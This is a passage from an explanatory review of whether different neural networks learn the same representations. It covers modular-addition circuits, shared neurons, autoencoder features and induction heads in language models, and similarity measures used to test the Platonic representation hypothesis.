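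They also prove a theorem about how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random and adds up their cosines with equal weights, so that the correct answer scores m. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm. Here n is the modulus, which was p above. For n = 113, a probability of 0.9 and a lead of half the maximum score (δ = 0.5), the right-hand side is about 15.1, so 16 frequencies are enough. The number grows only with the logarithm of n. Making n ten times as large adds between five and six frequencies.

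But the networks of Nanda and colleagues used only three to eight frequencies. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that 16 random frequencies will usually be enough. Fewer may be enough too, and training doesn't have to pick frequencies at random. With equal weights, the five frequencies in the main network give the correct answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.59. That lead is 48 percent of the maximum score, almost what the theorem guarantees for 16 random frequencies. A network doesn't need such a large lead to be right. A single frequency is enough to put the correct answer first, though McCracken and colleagues report that networks rarely learn such solutions. The theorem therefore can't predict how many frequencies a particular network will use.

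How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus is easier to test. McCracken and colleagues trained clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones on moduli of very different sizes, and the number closely followed a logarithmic curve. This holds only for some architectures. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers learns every available frequency (56 for n = 113). Adding trainable vectors or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

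### A discovery or a coarser description?

All programs that add correctly share some description, even if it is just "it adds". A description that covers both the clock and pizza algorithms is therefore interesting only if it rules out some other program that adds correctly.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a ReLU unit whose input is a wave fires on an approximate coset. This rules out very little once we know that the units follow waves, because an approximate coset can be any run of neighbours on the circle, and a wave is above zero on exactly such a run.

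They also replaced the inputs of hidden units with fitted waves, and the networks still answered every question correctly across many training settings, depths and architectures. In the later layers of transformers, they had to include waves in a + b as well as in a and b separately. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. These results were not inevitable, because a network could instead add the two numbers on a straight line and subtract n whenever the total is n or more, or it could store a separate rule for each sum.

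Either of those would refute the claim that all networks use the template. A family of networks with trainable vectors would also refute it if the number of frequencies grew in proportion to n. The networks without clean circles, especially those whose vectors form a line, are an obvious place to look for a counterexample. They may still fit the template, because plotting waves of different frequencies against each other also produces looping curves. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group use cosets or approximate cosets, and they say that the groups between the cyclic ones and the full sets of shuffles remain untested.

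A later paper with several of the same authors goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally at all. They start from the finding that the input to a first-layer unit is usually a sum of two waves,

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where φ and ψ set the positions of the peaks. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the layer retains only the sum of the vectors for a and b, as in the pizza. If they vary independently, the layer retains both angles, and its activity patterns form a torus. Neither case gives the clock, which needs products. The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs. With constant and with ordinary attention, φ and ψ were mostly close to equal. They even downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that two directions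 accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in a group of its first-layer units, as the pizza predicts.

This is good evidence that the original account of the clock gets the first layer wrong, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. On a statistical measure of the distance between two sets of networks, constant and ordinary attention differed by only 0.03 in the positions of the peaks. But they differed by 0.77 in the test that compares changes to the two input vectors, where the most different designs differed by 1.38. A fourth design, which keeps the two input vectors separate, learned the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality because they regard the pizza's disc as a flattened torus.

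Whether there is one algorithm or two depends on what we want to predict. The template gives a good idea of what the units of a new network trained on modular addition will look like. But to predict whether errors will depend on a − b after we delete all but one frequency from a trained network, we also need to know whether the network is closer to a pizza or a clock. To know which frequency to delete, we have to inspect the network itself, since different seeds lead to different frequencies. The networks share the template, but only those with similar architectures agree on clock or pizza. A claim about universality therefore means little unless it specifies whether it is about the template, the choice between clock and pizza, or the frequencies.

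The agreement at the level of waves has held up in new settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator trained on modular addition with pictures in place of numbers. The generator also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. One of the studies it cites is by Zhong and colleagues, but most of their networks failed the test for clean circles.

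### Path integration as group composition

Path integration is also a group task, since the animal's position is the combination of all its steps so far. Dorrell and colleagues used the equation g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for grid cells. Multiplying the weight matrices W for two steps gives the matrix for the combined step, so they serve the same purpose as the matrices ρ.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that receive a sequence of k group elements and have to output their combination. A fixed list of numbers x determines the code for the elements, both in the input and in the target. They prove that a network with one hidden layer and very small starting weights learns one irreducible representation at a time (or a pair, if the matrices are complex). The next one is always the one with the largest value of

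‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C d)^((k−1)/2)

where ‖x̂[ρ]‖ is the strength of the representation ρ in the code x, d is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 or 2 depending on whether they are real or complex. If the code gives every representation the same strength, the network learns those with small matrices first.

Marchetti and colleagues describe this as a form of strong universality, and use it to explain why Chughtai and colleagues found no strict order. The value of a four-dimensional representation of S5 is only 12 percent higher than that of a five-dimensional one with two elements, but 2.7 times as high with ten. However, the proof assumes that no two representations tie. In modular addition with the usual encoding, which gives each number its own input unit, all the frequencies tie. The random starting weights then determine which frequencies the network learns, which is consistent with the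 variation researchers see between seeds.

The architecture still affects how a network combines the elements. With one hidden layer, the number of units required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Marchetti and colleagues' construction for addition modulo 7 uses 18 units to add two numbers and 16,896 to add ten. A recurrent network can add one number at a time, so it needs no more units for longer sequences. A deep network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The researchers prove that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Their evidence from trained recurrent networks is partial. On a flat grid whose opposite edges join up, the networks learned representations one at a time, and their recurrent weights roughly separated into one block for each representation.

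Kunin, Kymn and colleagues (2026), in *A group theoretic perspective on path integration*, apply the same approach to grid cells. They prove, and confirm in experiments, that a simple recurrent network learns representations in the order of their contribution to the target. For movement on a flat surface, the representations are plane waves, the components of a hexagonal map. Each hidden unit abruptly specialises in a single representation. Units that share a representation form what Kunin and colleagues call a module, with their phases spread out evenly. They suggest that this may help explain why real grid cells come in modules and appear suddenly as an animal develops. However, a unit that follows a single wave resembles a band cell, not a grid cell. Which waves the network learns first also depends on both the group and the target code, because the order follows each wave's contribution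 to the target. The target code also mattered when Sorscher and colleagues changed the shape of the place fields.

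## Language models: shared neurons, features and circuits

Researchers can read an algorithm for modular addition from a network's weights, but they have worked out only small parts of how a language model continues a text. They therefore compare individual neurons, features and circuits across language models to find out whether the models learn the same algorithm.

The idea that such pieces recur comes from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called it universality and stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They thought that if the strongest form of this held, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. Their evidence was mainly two kinds of unit in image networks: curve detectors, which respond to curves at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors, which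 respond where a finely patterned area borders a smooth one. Both kinds appeared in four networks of different design. A few simple features also formed in networks trained on pictures of places instead of the usual ImageNet photographs.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". They said better evidence would require establishing what a feature is in several networks, then showing that similar weights connect it to earlier features in each. Units in two networks can respond to the same pictures without detecting the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active together. Most of the later work on language models falls short of this standard because it matches components by correlation.

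### Neurons

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, in which every token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer uses this list and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a set of neurons then processes each token's list separately.

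In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons across five versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The five had the same architecture and training data and differed only in random seed, which favoured agreement. The researchers ran 100 million tokens of text through all five. For each neuron in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

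The best of about 100,000 candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything, so the search needs a null baseline. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. These mixtures carry much the same information as the neurons themselves. If a mixture matches as well as the best single neuron, the match says nothing about individual neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if

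(average best correlation with a neuron) − (average best correlation with a mixture) > 0.5

For example, a neuron with averages of 0.8 and 0.2 passes, and one with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 fails.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed. The share was also about 1.3 percent in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family, and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. Changing the seed is about the smallest change researchers can make to a model, so models that differ in more than their seeds should share even fewer neurons.

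Most of the neurons that passed were easy to interpret. The most common kind is active only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, to plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, so there are fewer distinct functions than neurons.

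A coarser pattern recurred much more reliably. Some neurons in the later layers raise the probability of a group of related tokens, such as years, and others lower it. In all five medium-sized models, the neurons that raise probabilities become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, but those that lower them outnumber them near the very end. Five Pythia models of different sizes showed much the same pattern. The two kinds of neurons therefore appear at similar depths across the models, even though nearly 99 percent of the models' neurons have no individual counterpart by this criterion.

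In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the five small models through training. On average, 4.7 percent of neurons were universal after a quarter of the training and 5.7 percent after three quarters. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The first checkpoint came too late to show when these neurons form. The figures also depend heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal, which has no principled basis. At the last checkpoint, 11.3 percent of neurons were universal with a threshold of 0.4, and 2.4 percent with a threshold of 0.6.

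Nandan and colleagues also set the output of some neurons to zero. The models' predictions changed a great deal without the universal neurons, especially those in the first layer, but hardly changed without the non-universal ones. The second result is hard to believe as described, because the paper reports removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94 percent of the total, which should badly damage a language model's predictions. The contrast is more believable if the researchers actually removed a smaller sample. It would then mean that a shared neuron matters more on average than an unshared one, but not that the shared neurons account for most of the models' performance. Gurnee and colleagues had found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, which may partly explain why removing them does more damage.

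### Features

One reason so few neurons match may be that the neuron is the wrong unit to compare. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, meaning a combination of activity across many neurons. Two models could then have the same features but no matching neurons.

Researchers look for these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activity of a language model. If x is the list of activities at some layer, the autoencoder computes

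f = σ( W_enc x + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where σ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α ( f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term makes x̂ a good copy of x. The second is a penalty that keeps most entries of f at zero. In a typical case, x has 768 entries and f has 24,576, of which a few dozen are active for any one token. The autoencoder thus rewrites the activity as a sum of a few directions, each a column of W_dec. Researchers treat each direction as a feature and find out what it responds to by reading the passages where it is active. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest entries of f.

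Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used autoencoders to compare eight pairs of language models. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They then checked whether the directions of the matched features were arranged similarly in both models. For example, if the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" point in similar directions in one model, their matches in the other should too.

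SVCCA, the measure that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used on recurrent networks, gave a similarity of 0.70 between features in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for features paired at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only about 0.20, still far above chance. Groups of features with related meanings also matched well. For 24 emotion-related features in two Pythia models, SVCCA gave 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group.

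These scores leave out most of each model's features. Lan and colleagues first dropped feature pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose strongest tokens have nothing in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. That usually left about 20 percent of the pairs, and only 7 percent for two Llama models. The two models being compared also split text into tokens in the same way, and several model pairs come from a single developer, so the models are not fully independent. The scores are good evidence that some groups of features are arranged similarly in related models.

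### How much the autoencoder adds

When a feature in one model has no match in the other, the other model may lack it, or the autoencoder trained on that model may have failed to find it. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) separated these possibilities by keeping the language model fixed. They trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed.

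An algorithm matched the 32,768 features of one autoencoder one to one with those of the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, both with a cosine of at least 0.7. Such a match would hardly ever happen by chance, because among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15.

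Only 42 percent of the features were shared. In a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match responded to fragments of longer words. Longer training made the autoencoders more alike, and adding features made them less alike.

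In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. About 52 percent reappeared in nearly every other autoencoder, and about 10 percent in almost none. Removing some of the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction of the layer's activity, and the model's predictions, far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. As a null baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the stable features largely disappeared. This check is useful because autoencoders trained on a random model can still yield features with plausible explanations.

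The individual directions of the unstable features did not recur, but the space they covered together mostly did. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, to show how this can happen. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. The features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe a plane.

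The share of stable features also depends on the design of the autoencoder. With the penalty in the formula above, 81 percent of features were stable, compared with 52 percent for TopK at about the same number of active features. However, the autoencoder with the penalty made a less accurate copy, capturing 83 percent of the variance compared with 89 percent for TopK. The percentage of features that two models are reported to share therefore depends partly on the choice of autoencoder.

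Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, measured the effects of the autoencoder, the seed and the architecture on a single scale. They compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model without attention that keeps a running state and updates it at each token. They trained autoencoders on every layer, ran a million tokens through the models, and found the best-correlated partner for each Pythia feature:

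| What differs from the original Pythia autoencoders | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder training only | 0.81 |
| Seed of the language model as well | 0.76 |
| Architecture of the language model as well (Mamba) | 0.74 |

Autoencoders trained on the same model fall 0.19 short of perfect agreement. Changing the language model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. This breakdown is approximate, but most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba would appear even if the models were identical. By contrast, a comparison of individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba found almost no similarity.

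More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba, but the most highly correlated features mostly respond to single tokens. Both models read the same tokens, so some of this agreement comes from the input and would not require shared computation. Features for broader themes usually correlated between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a feature may respond to the same theme in both models but more strongly to different examples in each.

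### Induction heads

Two models share a circuit only if the connections between their components correspond too. The best-known circuit in language models continues repeated sequences. If a text begins "Vera Lund laughed and Vera", the next token is probably "Lund". A transformer can predict this even if the name never occurred in its training data, but it needs two attention heads in different layers to do so.

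| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Vera | Lund | laughed | and | Vera |
| Added by the first head | – | Vera | Lund | laughed | and |

1. The first head, a previous-token head, copies information about each token to the position after it. Position 2 now holds both "Lund" and the information that "Vera" came before.
2. The second head, the induction head, works at position 5, where the current token is "Vera". It looks for an earlier position that "Vera" came before, and finds position 2.
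3. The induction head copies the token at position 2, which raises the probability of "Lund" as the next token.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) calls this a match-and-copy operation. The induction head has to come in a later layer because its search relies on information the previous-token head has added.

According to Trott, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found induction heads at similar relative depths in models of various sizes. Singh and colleagues describe the heads as forming around the time the loss falls abruptly during training. Models also become much better then at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. In one experiment, researchers altered the architecture so that this change came at a different point in training, and the heads and the improvement still appeared together. This suggests that the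 heads cause at least some of the improvement. It doesn't show the more ambitious hypothesis that they account for most in-context learning in large models, and Trott notes that researchers still debate how directly the heads are involved.

Researchers identify an induction head by what it does, so finding one in every model shows only that the models share a function. Trott lists two ways circuits can correspond besides function, depth and time of formation. They may interact with other components in the same way, or they may correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of possible weights.

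Trott measured when and in which layers Pythia models form heads that attend to the previous token, which carry out the first step of the induction circuit. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each. In every size, attention to the previous token rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95 percent of the variation, though larger models began slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The layer in which the heads formed was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

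Some of the agreement in development was to be expected, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The timing of the rise is more informative, although Trott had few checkpoints after the first thousand steps and could have missed small differences. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions.

More complicated circuits may behave similarly. Trott cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models, including one that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits developed along roughly similar paths in models of different sizes. But all the Pythia models learned from the same data, so the data may explain the similarity just as well as the task does.

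Models that differ only in random seed don't always develop alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal organisation of four such models. The overall layout was very similar in all four, but a group of spacing-related tokens separated from the main body of the map during training in only two of them.

### The same circuit without attention

Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't literally contain an induction head, but it can continue repeated sequences, and Wang and colleagues investigated how. In terms of the example above, they replaced "Lund" with another name and recorded the resulting activity. They then inserted this activity into the original run, one part at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for "Lund" fell.

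The running state in layer 17 of 24 mattered most. Before information enters this state, a local convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it. This combines "Vera" and "Lund", and the layer stores the pair in its state while the model processes the next token, "laughed". When "Vera" appears again, the model uses it to retrieve "Lund".

Both architectures therefore link each token to the one before it, store the link, and use the current token to look up what followed it last time. Described this way, they share an algorithm but implement it with different components. The task explains part of this similarity, because a network can't continue an arbitrary repeated sequence without retaining which token followed which. But the task doesn't determine the details. For example, Mamba could store the pair as soon as it reads "Lund", and Wang and colleagues don't know why it waits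 for one more token. They also compared the circuits by inspection, without measuring their similarity or setting a baseline for it.

### Three questions about code models

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two open-weight coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on a list of programming-language constructs fixed in advance, 58 for Python and 57 for Rust. An induction circuit, by contrast, is a single behaviour, which researchers chose because they already understood it.

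For each programming construct, such as a "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 pieces of code that had only that construct in common, and kept the neurons that were active for all of them. A second set of 50 used the keyword outside its normal role, for example in a comment. Neurons active for both sets were responding to the word, and the rest were specific to the construct. The "concept fraction" is the share of neurons that were specific to the construct. If 200 neurons responded to every loop and 150 of them also responded to the word "for" alone, the loop's concept fraction would be 50/200, or 0.25.

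The rankings of constructs by concept fraction were fairly similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, the fractions peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but around layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The sets of active neurons also grew differently from layer to layer. For simple Python statements such as "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what a model represents but not for how it organises the computation.

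Separating these questions is useful, but the evidence for each answer has weaknesses. Both models received the same code, and Wilam says the concept fraction depends largely on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the programming language. Two models could therefore produce similar rankings even if they process the constructs quite differently.

The difference in layers also depends on how active a neuron must be to count, and the signal nearly vanished at the lower thresholds Wilam tried. Simple classifiers could identify constructs from the activity in any of Qwen's 28 layers with at least 97.6 percent accuracy, so the information is not confined to the layers where the concept fraction peaks. Wilam tested the effect of removing neurons only in Qwen and only for Python, where four of seven constructs gave the predicted result by a clear margin.

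One difference is in content, which models are supposed to share. In Qwen, nine Rust keywords connected with types and traits had heavily overlapping sets of neurons, even though the keywords look nothing alike. Their average overlap was 0.54, compared with 0.11 for random groups of nine. Wilam did not detect this group in DeepSeek. The cause of the difference can't be determined from only two models, which differ in data and architecture as well as seed.

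Someone who wants to transfer a result from one model to another may be able to reuse a list of concepts worth looking for, but probably not a layer number.

### How much of a model recurs

Smaller components are less likely to recur across language models. Very few individual neurons have counterparts in other models, even when the models differ only in random seed. Features match much more often, and much of their remaining mismatch comes from the autoencoders used to extract them. The match-and-copy algorithm recurs across seeds and model sizes, and in at least one architecture without attention heads. Different kinds of neuron also appear in the same order through the layers, at least in the GPT-2 and Pythia models.

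These findings can't be combined into a single figure for how much of a language model is shared. The neuron studies report the shared fraction of all neurons, while the feature studies report the shared fraction of the features an autoencoder found, which leave out part of the model's activity. No such fraction can be calculated for circuits, because nobody has a complete list of the circuits in any large language model. The circuits researchers have compared are also a favourable sample. Trott expects induction heads to generalise because their job is simple and closely tied to predicting the next token. Circuits for rarer or more complicated abilities may vary more, and researchers who start from well-understood circuits will tend to miss them.

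A better measure would keep only the components that two models share, remove everything else, and check how well each model still predicts text. Gerasimov and colleagues come closest by comparing the damage from removing stable features with the damage from removing unstable ones. But their stable features are those that recur across autoencoders trained on one model, and another model may not have them. All these comparisons also use small models, with at most nine billion parameters. Trott points out that most developers don't release versions of a model trained from different seeds, so outside researchers usually can't make even the simplest comparison for larger models.

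## The Platonic representation hypothesis: what similarity scores measure

A language model trained only on text and a vision model trained only on pictures have no training data in common, and they learn different tasks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such models still represent things more and more alike as they improve, and that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name compares a network's training data to the shadows on the wall in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all that the prisoners there can see of the world.

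Neuroscientists who claim convergence usually attribute it to a particular task, but Huh and colleagues think it arises mainly because all the data come from the same world and because a capable model has to handle a large number of tasks.

### The evidence and the proposed causes

Because the units of two models don't correspond, researchers can't compare their activity directly, but they can compare which items each model represents as similar. Huh and colleagues did this with 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training task and training pictures. By this measure, the models that did well on many visual tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker models were.

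"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and checked whether the two kinds of model represented the same items as similar. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the vision models. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely.

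Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, applied to the many tasks that a capable model handles. This principle limits the number of solutions, but not how much they differ. The second is that a larger model is more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. The third is that networks favour simple solutions, a tendency Huh and colleagues expect to be stronger in larger networks.

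They also give a mathematical account of where the convergence might end. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best representation f for this task satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If a and b each have a probability of 1 percent and are independent, P(a, b) is 0.01 percent and the logarithm is zero. If P(a, b) is 0.5 percent, the ratio is 50 and the logarithm is about 3.9. Now suppose every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a vision learner and a language learner arrive at the same similarities.

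Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models can agree only as far as their inputs share information. They also say that robotics shows no comparable convergence yet, that specialised systems may never converge, and that researchers may cause some of the agreement by trying to build human-like systems. The agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

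### Global and local measures

That score counts shared neighbours. For each item i, researchers find the k items that each model places closest to it. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these two sets, the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items of

(number of items in both N_A(i) and N_B(i)) / k

This measure is local, because it ignores everything outside the k nearest neighbours. It also ignores how far away the neighbours are.

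Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which uses every pair of items. For each model, researchers make a table K whose entry K(i, j) is the dot product of the activities for items i and j. They subtract averages so that every row and column sums to zero, and compare the two models' tables K and L:

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² · Σ L(i, j)² )

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional.

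The two measures can disagree. Suppose two models each represent five items with the activity of a single unit:

| | cat | dog | car | bus | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 20 |

In both models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and the bus, and the apple's nearest neighbour is the bus. With k = 1, the neighbour score is therefore 1, even though model A places the vehicles near the animals and model B places them near the apple. With one unit per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, which is 0.43. Raising k to 2 lowers the neighbour score to 0.8, because the second-closest item to each vehicle is the dog in model A and the apple in model B.

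Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only "a very weak trend", even among models of the same kind. They then chose the neighbour score with k = 10, arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. The argument is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis, because having matching neighbours is a much weaker condition than sharing a model of reality.

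### How high the scores are by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of units in a layer. Any two unrelated units correlate slightly by chance over a limited set of items. CKA in effect adds up squared correlations over all pairs of units, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and wider layers have more pairs. For two layers of independent random numbers, with d units each and n items, CKA is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is 0.2 for 256 units and 0.8 for 4,096 units. The effect is smaller in real layers, whose units are not independent. The neighbour score has the same chance level at any width, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

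The other reason is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a null baseline:

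1. They shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with a random caption. Every layer gets the same shuffle.
2. They compare all the layers again and keep the highest score.
3. They repeat this many times and find the score t that only about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed.
4. If the real score s is above t, they report (s − t)/(1 − t). Otherwise they report zero.

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.30 and their shuffles give a t of 0.10, while two large models have a score of 0.50 and a t of 0.36. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.22, even though the large models' raw score is much higher.

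Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

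Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random numbers are a good guide to the effect of width. They suggest that wider layers have more room to keep the directions for different attributes apart, which would increase real agreement between models. The shuffling test doesn't depend on whether they are right, because it uses the models' actual activity. Agreement that depends on pairing each picture with its own caption disappears in the shuffles, so the correction doesn't remove it from the score. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.45 may come from such agreement.

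### Neighbours and distances

Gröger and colleagues' local measure counts neighbours, while their global measures depend on distances or correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this mixes two differences, whether a measure is local or global and whether it counts neighbours or uses distances or correlations. To separate them, the paper uses a global measure that does not compare distances between models. If all the items in each model were tied together with the least possible total length of string, the score would be the fraction of links that the two models share. In the five-item example, the string runs from cat to dog to car to bus to apple in both models, so the score is 1.

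All 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. You et al. then counted a shared link in full only if the two models also agreed on its length, after adjusting for overall scale. Under one rule, a link counts about half if the lengths differ by 7 percent. The neighbour score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the string score to 35 percent. Counting some links only in part was bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter.

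You et al. conclude that networks converge on relations between items, both locally and globally, and much less on distances. The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because the shortest string always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so more than half of its links are local. Across the 204 pairs, the string score and the neighbour score had a rank correlation of 0.97.

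Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why models would agree on neighbours but not distances. In their account, each thing has a small number of attributes, and good models encode the same attributes but weight them differently. A dog and a cat share many attributes, so they are close in every model, but how close depends on the weights. The account also predicts that models agree more about things they have seen more often. They confirmed this for English words, finding that language models agreed with text-embedding models more about common words than about rare ones.

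### From a thousand items to 15 million

Both corrections used the same 1,024 pictures and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for the neighbours of these items in much larger collections. For one vision model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the neighbour scores were:

| Items to choose neighbours from | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
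| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

On average, the two models shared 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the small collection and only 0.08 in the large one, or about one neighbour for every twelve items.

For example, if a collection contains a photograph of a car and only one other car, both models may match the photograph to that car because nothing else is similar. With millions of items, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to another that names the same make.

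A larger collection makes any comparison harder, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind. Two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for pictures and captions held steady when k was kept at 1 percent of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours in a collection of 15 million. The vision and language models therefore share mostly a division into broad categories. The neighbourhoods that Gröger and colleagues call local are broad too, because ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 percent.

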